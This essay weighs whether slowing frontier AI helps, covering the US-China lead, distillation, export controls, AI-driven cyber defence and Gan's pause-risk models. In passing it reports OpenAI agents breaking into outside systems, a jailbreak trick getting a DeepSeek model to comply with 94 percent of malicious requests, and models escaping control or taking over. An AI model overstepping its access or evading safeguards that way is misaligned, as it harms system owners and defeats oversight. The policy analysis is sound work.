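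All of these tests compare models that outsiders can use. If American companies keep stronger models in-house than Chinese companies do, the true lead is longer, and if Chinese companies hold back more, it is shorter.

### Why a halt would slow the followers too

The AI Futures Project expects that China would take about a year to catch up after an American halt, even though the American lead is only four to eight months. Much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, so after a halt it would soon run out of new American work to copy.

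Together, the two estimates imply how much the followers depend on the leader. If Chinese developers needed 12 months to make four to eight months' worth of progress at today's pace, they would be moving at one-third to two-thirds of their present speed. Over that year, the United States would lose 12 months of progress and China would lose four to eight, for a leakage rate between −33 and −67 percent. Climate economists also found negative leakage in some of their models, though here it comes from followers copying the leader.

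Negative leakage wouldn't stop China from catching up, but it would give the United States more time. Suppose the American lead is six months, and half of China's speed depends on American progress. The table shows how long the lead would last at different American speeds.

| US speed, compared with today | Lead lasts | Lead lasts if China's speed doesn't depend on US progress |
|---|---|---|
| Full halt | 12 months | 6 months |
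| 25% | 16 months | 8 months |
| 50% | 24 months | 12 months |
| 75% | 48 months | 24 months |

In this simple calculation, American companies gain the same 12 months of extra time at every speed. A full halt uses up that time in one year. At half speed, companies take two years to make one year's progress, which is also a 12-month delay. This fits the AI Futures Project's view that the United States can gain "at most a year or so" by slowing down alone. In the group's worked example, a good system of risk limits would cut the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75 percent to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead. Both figures are rough judgements, and the group says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will advance and how hard alignment is.

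The American government could also lift its limit if China were about to take the lead. But it would have to notice in time, and China's best model might be one that nobody outside the company that built it had seen.

How much Chinese companies copy US models is uncertain. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, collects the allegations in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Anthropic attributes at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude to four Chinese companies, which it says used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. One of them, MiniMax, reportedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. These numbers come from a competitor, and nobody has checked them independently. McGuire says Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Claude when users ask, and he takes this as a further sign of distillation.

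Copying can't explain all of China's progress. McGuire notes that distillation replaces only part of the training process, and Chinese engineers invented several techniques that American companies now use. On Epoch's index, the gap between the two countries shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by that November. SCSP warns that such scores can't separate homegrown progress from progress due to distillation.

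tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, therefore want researchers to estimate what the gap would become if American companies slowed down. They divide China's capabilities into homegrown ones, based on its own chips, talent and data, and those derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models as research tools. *America First*, a newsletter essay from 2026, proposes measuring what share of each foreign model's ability comes from public American models. If the share is high, an American slowdown could work almost as well as a treaty and start much sooner. The essay calls this idea speculation.

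The essay also points out that a company can slow its releases without slowing its research. Delaying releases would cut off distillation while the leader kept advancing in private. That would protect the American lead, but it wouldn't give safety researchers more time before the next dangerous model.

### A lead that spies can take

A lead over China is worth little if Chinese spies can steal the leading model. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from secure against a determined government, so a race to superhuman AI could give China the same abilities soon after the United States developed them. It thinks slowing work on capabilities while "sprinting to increase security" might even leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most.

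An example with invented numbers shows how. If a company is six months ahead and has a 50 percent chance of losing its model to spies, its lead averages three months. Suppose it halts for three months to improve security, and its rival advances at half speed during the halt. The lead shrinks to four and a half months, but if the better security cuts the chance of theft to 10 percent, the average lead rises to about four months. The halt helps only if the company becomes more secure, and its existing model can still be stolen before the work is done.

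Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar argument and adds that racing also causes delays. OpenAI had to stop training after its agents broke into outside systems, and it later cancelled a release. Parrack estimates that failed runs, forced pauses and the cancellation set the company back weeks to months. If a steadier pace prevents such accidents, it shrinks the lead by less than the speed limit suggests.

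### How export controls pay for a slowdown

Parrack thinks America's real advantage is its AI compute, which is about nine times China's. Extra chips let a company run more experiments and more automated researchers, although the gains diminish. A leading American company with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart might do research 1.9 times as fast. It could match the Chinese company's speed with less than 30 percent of its current research compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Parrack considers several ways this could fail, including China pooling its chips in one project.

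The compute advantage depends partly on US export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Anthropic, which competes with the companies it wants to restrict, argues that stricter controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. That would leave much more time for a slowdown than a lead of four to eight months.

Like other restrictions, export controls lead people to look for substitutes. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the computer maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander cites IFP's projections for 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add 10 times as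 much, and if the US government allowed sales of a powerful chip then under discussion, about twice as much. By these figures, smuggling returns roughly 15 to 20 percent of the compute that the controls would otherwise deny to China, so the controls keep most of their effect.

Domestic chips could be a more lasting substitute. If controls push China to build its own industry sooner, the United States gains a lead now but loses influence later. Alexander says China did speed up chip development after the controls tightened in 2023, but expects the effort to take a decade or more to pay off. Anthropic sees little evidence that the effort threatens the American lead, and notes that Beijing's largest chip programmes began before the controls. It cites an analysis in which China's Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. On those figures, the risk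 of speeding up China's chip industry looks acceptable for a slowdown in the next few years, but they are weak evidence about the 2030s.

### Would customers switch to Chinese models?

If American models stopped improving, the best Chinese models would soon be almost as good, and some are already cheaper. According to a Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, China's open-weight models are four months behind and far less expensive. But McGuire notes that Moonshot charges more for Kimi K3 than American companies charge for some versions of their flagship models. Businesses have also been slower to adopt open-weight models than closed ones, according to Anthropic.

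Chinese models seem easier to misuse. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. But a law firm doesn't become dangerous by switching to a cheaper Chinese model, and criminals can download an open-weight model whether or not American companies slow down. The larger danger is probably that Chinese developers would spend the revenue from new customers on research.

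The design of the slowdown affects how many customers leave. An AI Futures Project proposal would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research. American companies would then have more capacity to sell and could cut prices, which might keep customers even as the companies' models improved more slowly.

### How much of the lead would safety rules cost?

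Many proposed safety rules would hardly slow anyone down. Alexander estimates that laws requiring companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test models for dangerous abilities would cost about 1 percent of a training run. Outside audits and chip tracking might add perhaps another 1 percent. Together, these would reduce America's compute advantage from tenfold to about 9.8-fold. Since Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, the lead would shrink by three to six days.

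The blogger Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of Alexander's points but rejects this conclusion in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, on the blog Strange Loop Canon. Krishnan thinks compliance slows a whole organisation by adding meetings, lawyers and uncertainty. Facebook's 2,000 legal staff make up only 2.5 percent of its employees, but Krishnan thinks they slow the company by much more than that. Rules also tend to accumulate. If the actual delay were ten times Alexander's figure, it would take up one or two months of a four-to-eight-month lead, which is no longer trivial.

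Krishnan does not measure this friction, so the size of its effect is a guess. Alexander also thinks some rules could widen America's lead. For example, California's SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased model weights, which may encourage them to keep out Chinese spies. Krishnan and Alexander are mainly discussing disclosure and testing. Amodei's proposal to wait 60 to 90 days before letting a new model help with AI research is a much larger restriction, and Alexander accepts that the Chinese threat could one day become a relevant objection if rules were strong enough to slow American AI substantially.

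Alexander and Krishnan also disagree about China's plans. Alexander thinks Beijing is content to stay a year or two behind and win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons. Krishnan replies that the head of DeepSeek believes in superintelligence and that the Chinese government can redirect money very quickly. If an American slowdown convinced Beijing that it could win, Chinese research might speed up, and calculations based on its current pace would be too optimistic.

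### What Washington and Beijing say

American officials are mostly unwilling to give up the country's lead in AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States would lose its advantage over China under a moratorium and that companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies held accountable but also stressed staying ahead, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-backed Global Times.

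Amodei accepts a slower pace as long as authoritarian states don't build powerful AI first. Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that he would support a full pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. Anthropic fears that the Chinese government would use the best AI for surveillance, repression and cyberattacks. It adds that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025.

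Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A small advantage in AI models doesn't automatically bring military dominance, which also depends on factories, energy and alliances. Bauschard also asks why we should assume the United States would still control AI that was powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

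Beijing sees the American proposals as an attempt to hold China back. Its commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony in AI", as Stan reports. Amodei gave the ministry some grounds for this. He wrote that his proposed restrictions on chips and distillation would "widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years, according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms expert quoted by Qi, predicted that no company would really slow down, because each wants the others to slow down while it continues at the same pace.

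Export controls therefore give the United States more time to slow down alone, but they also make it harder to persuade China to join, a drawback that compute ratios don't reflect. Anthropic believes that a large lead would improve the chances of an agreement by strengthening America's bargaining position. Chinese officials could equally decide to catch up before negotiating.

China's leaders have their own reasons to worry about AI. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car that nobody should accelerate without working brakes. A national safety framework, published that September under the direction of China's internet regulator, lists loss of human control among the risks that developers should prevent. Neither statement commits China to limiting the pace of development, but they make it harder to assume that China would race ahead regardless of the danger.

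### When rules spread abroad

Rules can spread to other countries, just as the activities they restrict can move there. *The Brussels Effect* (2020), by the legal scholar Anu Bradford, explains how this happens with European standards. A company that wants European customers has to follow European rules, and if making two versions of a product is expensive, it may follow them everywhere. Foreign governments may then copy the rules, partly because their own exporters already comply.

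Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that parts of the EU's AI rules would spread abroad, both because companies would follow them elsewhere and because other governments would adopt similar rules. The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it trained the model, so it reaches Chinese developers who sell there. But companies can also keep models out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation.

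A speed limit on research would spread to other countries less easily than a product standard, because a company can sell the same model in Europe no matter how fast the model was trained. Foreign companies would have more reason to follow the limit if a government required it for access to its customers or chips.

Governments may also copy a slowdown because they share the fear behind it. Alexander writes that China is having its own debate over whether it can put safety first without losing to America. He thinks the Chinese factions that favour safety might have more room to act if America signalled that it takes safety seriously, though he has modest rules in mind rather than a slowdown. The AI Futures Project thinks China might match an American slowdown without a treaty. It suggests that the United States first set a limit it could maintain on its own, then tighten it if China adopts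 similar rules and relax it if China speeds up.

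## Protection that would not be built

Suppose every country adopted the same slowdown, so that no work moved abroad and no careless developer took the lead. The slowdown could still put people in more danger if the delayed models would have protected them from some threat.

### Lost defences and other lost benefits

A slowdown that delays a cure for cancer causes deaths, and a full comparison has to include them. But cancer doesn't become more dangerous while researchers wait for a better model, and nobody is planning to exploit the delay. Defensive uses of AI, such as repairing software or developing a vaccine against an engineered virus, protect people from an attack, so their value depends on whether they are ready before it happens. A hospital that fixes a software flaw a month before criminals learn to use it avoids the whole attack, but may avoid very little if it fixes the flaw a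 month after.

The distinction fails when AI would reduce other large dangers. A drug that worked against many viruses would treat ordinary patients and also protect people from natural pandemics and engineered viruses. As an invented example, suppose a pandemic that would kill 10 million people has a 2 percent chance of starting in any given year, and the drug would save half of them. Delaying the drug by a year would mean 100,000 more expected deaths. In a world of 8 billion people, a slowdown would make up for that loss if it cut the chance of an AI disaster that killed everyone by 1 in 80,000. With numbers of this size, lost medical benefits could outweigh a slowdown that barely reduced the risk of catastrophe, but probably not one that reduced it by whole percentage points.

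### Who gets the stronger model first

A slowdown leaves people more open to attack only if stronger models find or fix weaknesses that weaker ones miss, and defenders can act on the results in time. Attackers must also be on course to get similar capabilities anyway, and the restriction must delay defenders longer than it delays attackers.

The last condition is easier to see with a little algebra. Let D be the month when defenders get a new model, R the number of months they then need to find, fix and install everything important, and T the month when attackers get an equally capable model. Systems stay exposed for

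D + R − T

months, or not at all if the result is zero or less. If a slowdown delays both sides equally, D and T rise together and the exposure stays the same. It grows if defenders lose more time than attackers. It shrinks if attackers lose more time, or if defenders use the wait to get some of the repairs done with the models they already have.

### What stronger models find

Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, a large test of AI for defence, on 7 April. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and the company had no safeguards strong enough for a public release. It instead gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

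Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within about a month. Using Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, a weaker model.

Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, but government tests support the same conclusion. One test simulates an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The leading US models completed 28.5 of its 32 steps on average and the open-weight Kimi K3 completed 17, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Models have improved since then. Mythos 5, released in June, couldn't complete the hardest simulated network AISI gave it. By December, two OpenAI models had beaten the most difficult one the institute had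 built, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026).

Strong models can also help with formal verification, proving mathematically that a program can't fail in a particular way. A proof protects against flaws nobody has found yet, but it used to take years of expert work, such as the 20 person-years spent verifying the core of one operating system. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs, including some that had gone unnoticed for years.

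The guarantees are narrow. For example, they show that single-threaded test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. An attacker could still exploit a different kind of flaw. But even a much stronger model can't find an error that a valid proof has ruled out, so these proofs are the best evidence that better AI could give defenders a lasting advantage.

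### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

A flaw stays dangerous until somebody checks the report, writes a patch and gets users to install it. These steps are especially slow for open-source software, which runs much of the internet and often depends on volunteer maintainers. Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By late May it had reported 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

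By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws of all severities in 680 software projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12 percent. That is about 90 patches a month since Anthropic's project began. At the same rate, maintainers would need another four years to patch the rest, although some reports will turn out to be wrong.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at a security company, is more critical in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He counted 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 as fixed. The first number overstates the backlog, because most findings were candidates that no person had checked. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates by early October. Neither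 the 217 nor the 629 includes repairs that Glasswing's partners made to their own code.

Garrity also questions Anthropic's claim that 94.2 percent of reviewed findings are real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that findings count as real even if they are duplicates or flaws that maintainers decided not to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor.

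Companies fix flaws much faster when the code is their own. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security product patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale.

Defenders therefore have more known flaws than they can fix, and existing models can help fix them. If developers stopped training stronger models, defenders would still have years of useful work. They would miss some flaws that a stronger model could find, but those flaws are dangerous mainly once attackers have a stronger model too, although a very skilled person might discover a few without one.

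### How long the head start lasted

Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so defenders lose their head start no later than when such a model matches the one they have been using. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the delay before open-weight models catch up a "preparation time". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) argues that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos Preview.

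| Closed model | Open-weight match | Head start | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026, on simulated attacks | Almost 7 months | AISI |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026, on shorter tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GLM-5.3, by about mid-September 2026 | About 5 months | Lambert |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights published November 2026 | About 5 months | AISI |

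Lambert may date the third match slightly too early. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Either way, defenders had much less time than they would need to clear the open-source backlog at the present pace.

The damage so far is harder to judge. In early autumn, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, Lambert saw little public evidence of harm and argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. Critical flaws in widely used software then emerged in a wave that people named "Black October". Researchers at Epoch AI also used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. Lambert largely stands by the original argument but is now nervous about it.

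VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it traced to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to criminals, or defenders may have fixed the important ones in time. We can infer little from this count about flaws that attackers found with their own models.

Attackers don't need the best model to make a profit. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that small and obscure targets used to be protected because skilled hackers were scarce, which made tailored attacks too expensive. An AI agent can attack thousands of these targets and make money even if most attempts fail. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a less capable open-weight model. AISI's test networks had no active defenders,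 so real attacks would probably fail more often.

Attackers seem likely to get strong models, but a slowdown by the leading companies would also delay the open-weight developers who learn from them.

### When a restriction stops the defenders

In mid-2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its version for the general public, according to a headline accompanying Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that officials were still debating how to release the two models on 23 June. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone could download, had just come out, and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. By late August, companies could scan their code with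 Mythos 5. Nobody knows how many repairs the order delayed, but it held back the defenders' best tool without stopping anyone from downloading GLM-5.2.

A developer's own safeguards can also hinder defensive work, though on a smaller scale. Fable 5 blocks "dual-use" security work, which helps attackers and defenders alike. A defender may, for example, write a working attack to check whether a flaw is real. SC Media reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that blocking suspicious activity as it happens "will create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work". One anonymous user complained online that Mythos 5 was far less useful than Mythos Preview, and had switched to an OpenAI model while preparing to use less restricted open-weight ones, though one complaint can't show how common the problem is. These safeguards don't hinder an attacker who uses GLM-5.2, which refused none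 of the offensive hacking tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Developers can help defenders without giving everyone the full model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos 5 in the background and give the customer only a patch or an alert, so the customer can't ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic also vets security teams and applies fewer restrictions to those it accepts. Zhuo and colleagues would go further and train AI agents to attack, but confine them to audited test networks and use the findings to build agents that can only defend.

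Vetting, like exemptions for essential pesticide uses, has limits, because an approved user could misuse the model or have their access stolen. It is also slow. Project Glasswing had grown to about 200 organisations by June, but Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands to need the most advanced tools. Products that deliver only patches and alerts can probably reach far more of them.

### Why biology is different

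In biology, much more of the defence is physical. Someone has to detect an outbreak, develop a vaccine or drug, manufacture it and get it to patients. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but US regulators didn't authorise it until that December. Most of the time went on testing and manufacturing, so a model that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only a few days.

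Ordinary drugs take longer still, typically seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. AI could shorten this by predicting whether a drug is toxic, choosing doses or replacing some of the patients in a trial's comparison group, but only if regulators accepted such methods. If the accepted methods saved a year, patients would gain twice as much time as they lost from a six-month delay in AI development. Amodei also thinks faster approval could help defend against biological attacks.

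Attackers also have physical work to do, since a genome on a computer harms nobody until someone makes the virus. But they can skip the safety trials, and they need only a small amount of a virus that spreads by itself. Research that IFP cites suggests models might help them with both the design and the laboratory work. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biological tasks and refused none of the tasks that could help with a weapon. These results don't establish that a novice could make one.

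In biology, a delay that held back attackers and defenders equally would therefore tend to help the defenders. They could use the time to build vaccine factories, stockpile protective equipment and improve ventilation, none of which needs a stronger model.

Screening is an important exception. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genomes of known pathogens. A strong model might help an attacker design a sequence that does the same damage as a known pathogen but looks unfamiliar. The company might then need an equally strong model to predict what the sequence does. Software that recognises new pathogens in samples from hospitals or sewage has a similar problem, although it also needs people to collect the samples. For these uses, as in cybersecurity, withholding a model from defenders could leave a gap that an attacker might exploit within weeks.

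### Release, use and training

The table compares five policies using the formula for exposure. All the numbers are invented except the five-month head start, which is based on the experience of 2026. Defenders need eight months for repairs if they start when the new model arrives, and each month they spend preparing with older models shortens the repairs by half a month.

| Restriction | Defenders get the model (D) | Attackers get a match (T) | Months of repairs (R) | Months exposed |
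|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 0 | Month 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Three-month delay in release, with defenders exempt | Month 0 | Month 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Three-month delay in release, for everyone | Month 3 | Month 6 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Six-month halt in training, by the leading country only | Month 6 | Month 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Six-month halt in training, by all countries | Month 6 | Month 11 | 5 | 0 |

In this example, delaying a release sets attackers back by one month because open-weight developers have less to copy. When the leading country halts alone, they advance at half speed.

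The most wasteful restriction is one that keeps an existing model from defenders. The developer has already created the danger by training the model, and rivals are catching up, so each month without access shortens the defenders' head start. If defenders are exempt, the same delay in release helps them, because they can use the model before it is widely available.

Releasing a model but banning its use for all hacking-related work would lose nearly as much protection as withholding it, but a rule that lets customers receive patches and not attack tools would lose much less.

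Limiting further training probably forgoes the least protection for now, because defenders have a large backlog of repairs that existing models can help with. This depends on defenders using the time to make those repairs. In this example, if preparing with older models saved no time, systems would be exposed for six months after a halt by the leading country alone and for three months after a worldwide halt. If the leading country halted alone for more than ten months, attackers would have the stronger model before defenders did.

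## What waiting does to the risk

Even if every developer in the world slowed down together and defenders kept all the tools they needed, the slowdown would change the danger from AI itself. People would live with today's models for longer before better ones arrived, and researchers would have longer to learn how to control the next ones. Waiting makes people safer only if what researchers learn reduces the risk by more than the extra exposure adds to it.

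### Danger per month and danger per advance

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes two kinds of risk. A state risk grows the longer the world stays in some condition. For example, a model that might escape its developers' control has another chance to do so every month it runs. A step risk comes from moving to a new condition, such as training a stronger model whose behaviour nobody yet knows. This risk depends on how far developers advance, not on how long they take.

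If a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each month, the chance of getting through a year safely is 0.99^12, or about 89 percent, so the risk for the year is about 11 percent. Adding up the twelve monthly rates gives a cumulative hazard, H, of 0.12. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) converts this into a probability with the formula 1 − e^(−H), which also gives about 11 percent.

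Suppose the company that owns this model plans to train a stronger one, and training it has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the company waits a year and learns nothing, it still faces that risk, plus a year of state hazard. The table shows the total risk after a year's wait, using invented numbers.

| Danger of the step after a year of research | Total risk if the current model's hazard is 1% a month | Total risk if it is 0.1% a month |
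|---|---|---|
| 20% (nothing learned) | 29% | 21% |
| 10% | 20% | 11% |
| 5% | 16% | 6% |

With the more dangerous current model, researchers have to halve the danger of the step just to keep the total risk from rising, while with the safer one, almost everything they learn reduces it. A pause is therefore worth more when the existing models are still fairly safe.

### When another month helps

In Gan's model, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces every later hazard in the same proportion. The value of pausing for a month is

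m × A − w

where A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, m is the rate at which research reduces it, and w is the state hazard of the model that the company keeps while it waits. Another month helps if the result is positive.

Gan again starts from the AI Futures Project's judgments that 18 months of full-speed development would carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, or about 40 percent under government risk limits. Gan treats the 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause at the start. For a pause to help that much, each month of safety research must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. This figure is no more reliable than the two judgments, because nobody has measured how much hazard safety research removes.

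The value of a month also depends on what the company does with its compute during the pause.

| Use of compute during the pause | Cumulative hazard removed by a month's pause at the start | When pausing stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research compute moves to safety | 0.255 | Month 16.7 |
| Safety research keeps its usual 5% | 0.117 | Month 15.9 |
| Everything goes to customers | 0.057 | Month 14.8 |

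Late in the period, keeping the current model is dangerous, and there is little hazard left that new knowledge could reduce. Pausing at that point does more harm than good, even if researchers work hard throughout the pause.

Gan shows that every month of delay is harmful if the state hazard is the same at every level of capability and advances add no danger of their own. Safety knowledge grows with calendar time, so any given month is equally dangerous whether the company moves quickly or slowly, but the slower company goes through more of these months before it finishes. This assumes that the danger ends when development does, perhaps because the finished AI helps to align its successors. Delay is useful when it postpones a greater danger than the present one until people are better prepared for it.

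If safety research achieved nothing, two of the AI Futures Project's proposals would raise the chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario. Reserving minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research would raise it by 5.4 percentage points. Making researchers use older models would raise it by 16.8 points, because this rule adds the most time near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

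Bostrom calculates the best delay for people alive today. He counts the 170,000 deaths each day against waiting, because superintelligence might prevent most of them. The best delay is longest when safety research advances fairly slowly. If research is fast, the danger soon becomes too small to justify waiting longer, and if it is extremely slow, waiting achieves little.

Companies can also learn more without waiting. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), moving compute from customers to safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any capability. Customers lose services worth 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the period. Learning counts in favour of delay only if it requires more time, or if delay frees up compute for it that nobody would otherwise give to safety.

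### Can a government limit both danger and delay?

The AI Futures Project suggests capping the risk each company may create, for example at 1 percent a month. A government worried about foreign rivals might also want to limit the delay to about a year, which is how long the group estimates China would take to catch up after an American halt. Gan asks whether a government could promise both the risk cap and the time limit.

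Gan's scenario caps the state hazard at 4.9 percent a month for three companies together. If researchers had no safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the cap, and they would have to halve it 5.8 times to meet it. Even if companies spent all their compute on safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the fitted rate of learning, for a total of 17.2 months. Full-speed development takes 18 months and the government allows 12 more, so 30 months are available.

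The two promises therefore cannot both be kept if the productivity of safety research is less than 0.57 times (17.2/30) its fitted value. At that threshold, a month of research at the usual 5 percent share removes about 4.8 percent of later hazard instead of 8.3 percent. This calculation is optimistic because it leaves no compute for building the models.

Gan also describes a plan that would work if research were at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. Companies spend the first year entirely on safety research and then follow their original development schedule, a year late. By then they have four times as much compute, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, but customers get no service for 30 months. Gan doesn't establish whether both promises can be kept if productivity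 is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the fitted value.

The plan depends on lessons from early models still applying to later ones. If half of those lessons became useless as capabilities rose, safety research would have to be more productive than the fitted value implies.

Many people think 75 percent is much too high. Gan cites forecasters who put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. The 0.57 figure stays the same at these lower risks only because Gan tightens the cap in proportion. A government could keep both promises more easily under the original cap.

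When safety research is less productive than expected, a cap on danger causes longer delays, reaching 25 months if research is half as productive as the fitted value and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A rule that fixes how companies divide their compute keeps development on schedule but leaves more risk. A government that doesn't know how productive the research will be has to choose whether it would rather accept longer delays or more risk.

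### Dangers that faster progress would end sooner

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) consider the speed of technology as a whole. They suppose that the yearly chance of human extinction depends only on how advanced technology is. If that chance never falls towards zero, people will eventually go extinct however fast technology advances. If it does eventually fall, faster progress takes the world through the dangerous levels sooner. Stopping would be the worst choice because even a small yearly risk eventually leads to catastrophe if it never falls. Going back to the technology of 1924 would mean living through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

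Trammell and Aschenbrenner also expect richer societies to give up more consumption for safety, so the risk might rise and then fall. In one of their examples, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of long-term survival by 0.7 percentage points, from a baseline of about 65 percent. By the same calculation, pausing all technology for one year would lower that chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point, a loss that even a slight improvement in AI safety during the year could outweigh.

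The case for speed is weaker when the danger comes from the advances themselves. If doubling the speed of progress doubles the danger per month, each advance is as dangerous as before. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use an exponent, ζ (zeta), for how steeply the danger per month rises with speed. If safety policy doesn't change, halving the speed multiplies the danger of each advance by 0.5^(ζ − 1). That danger falls by 29 percent if ζ is 1.5 and rises by 41 percent if ζ is 0.5. The value of ζ for AI is unknown.

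Their main result also assumes that all technologies, including vaccines and other protective tools, speed up together. If safety measures improve at their own pace, accelerating everything else can increase the risk, and in one of their examples it makes a catastrophe certain. A slowdown that holds back AI capabilities while safety research continues is the reverse of that example. In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high". That is a reason not to stop all technological growth permanently, but AI could still be advancing faster than the safest rate.

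Superhuman AI might also prevent other disasters, such as a pandemic from an engineered virus. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined.

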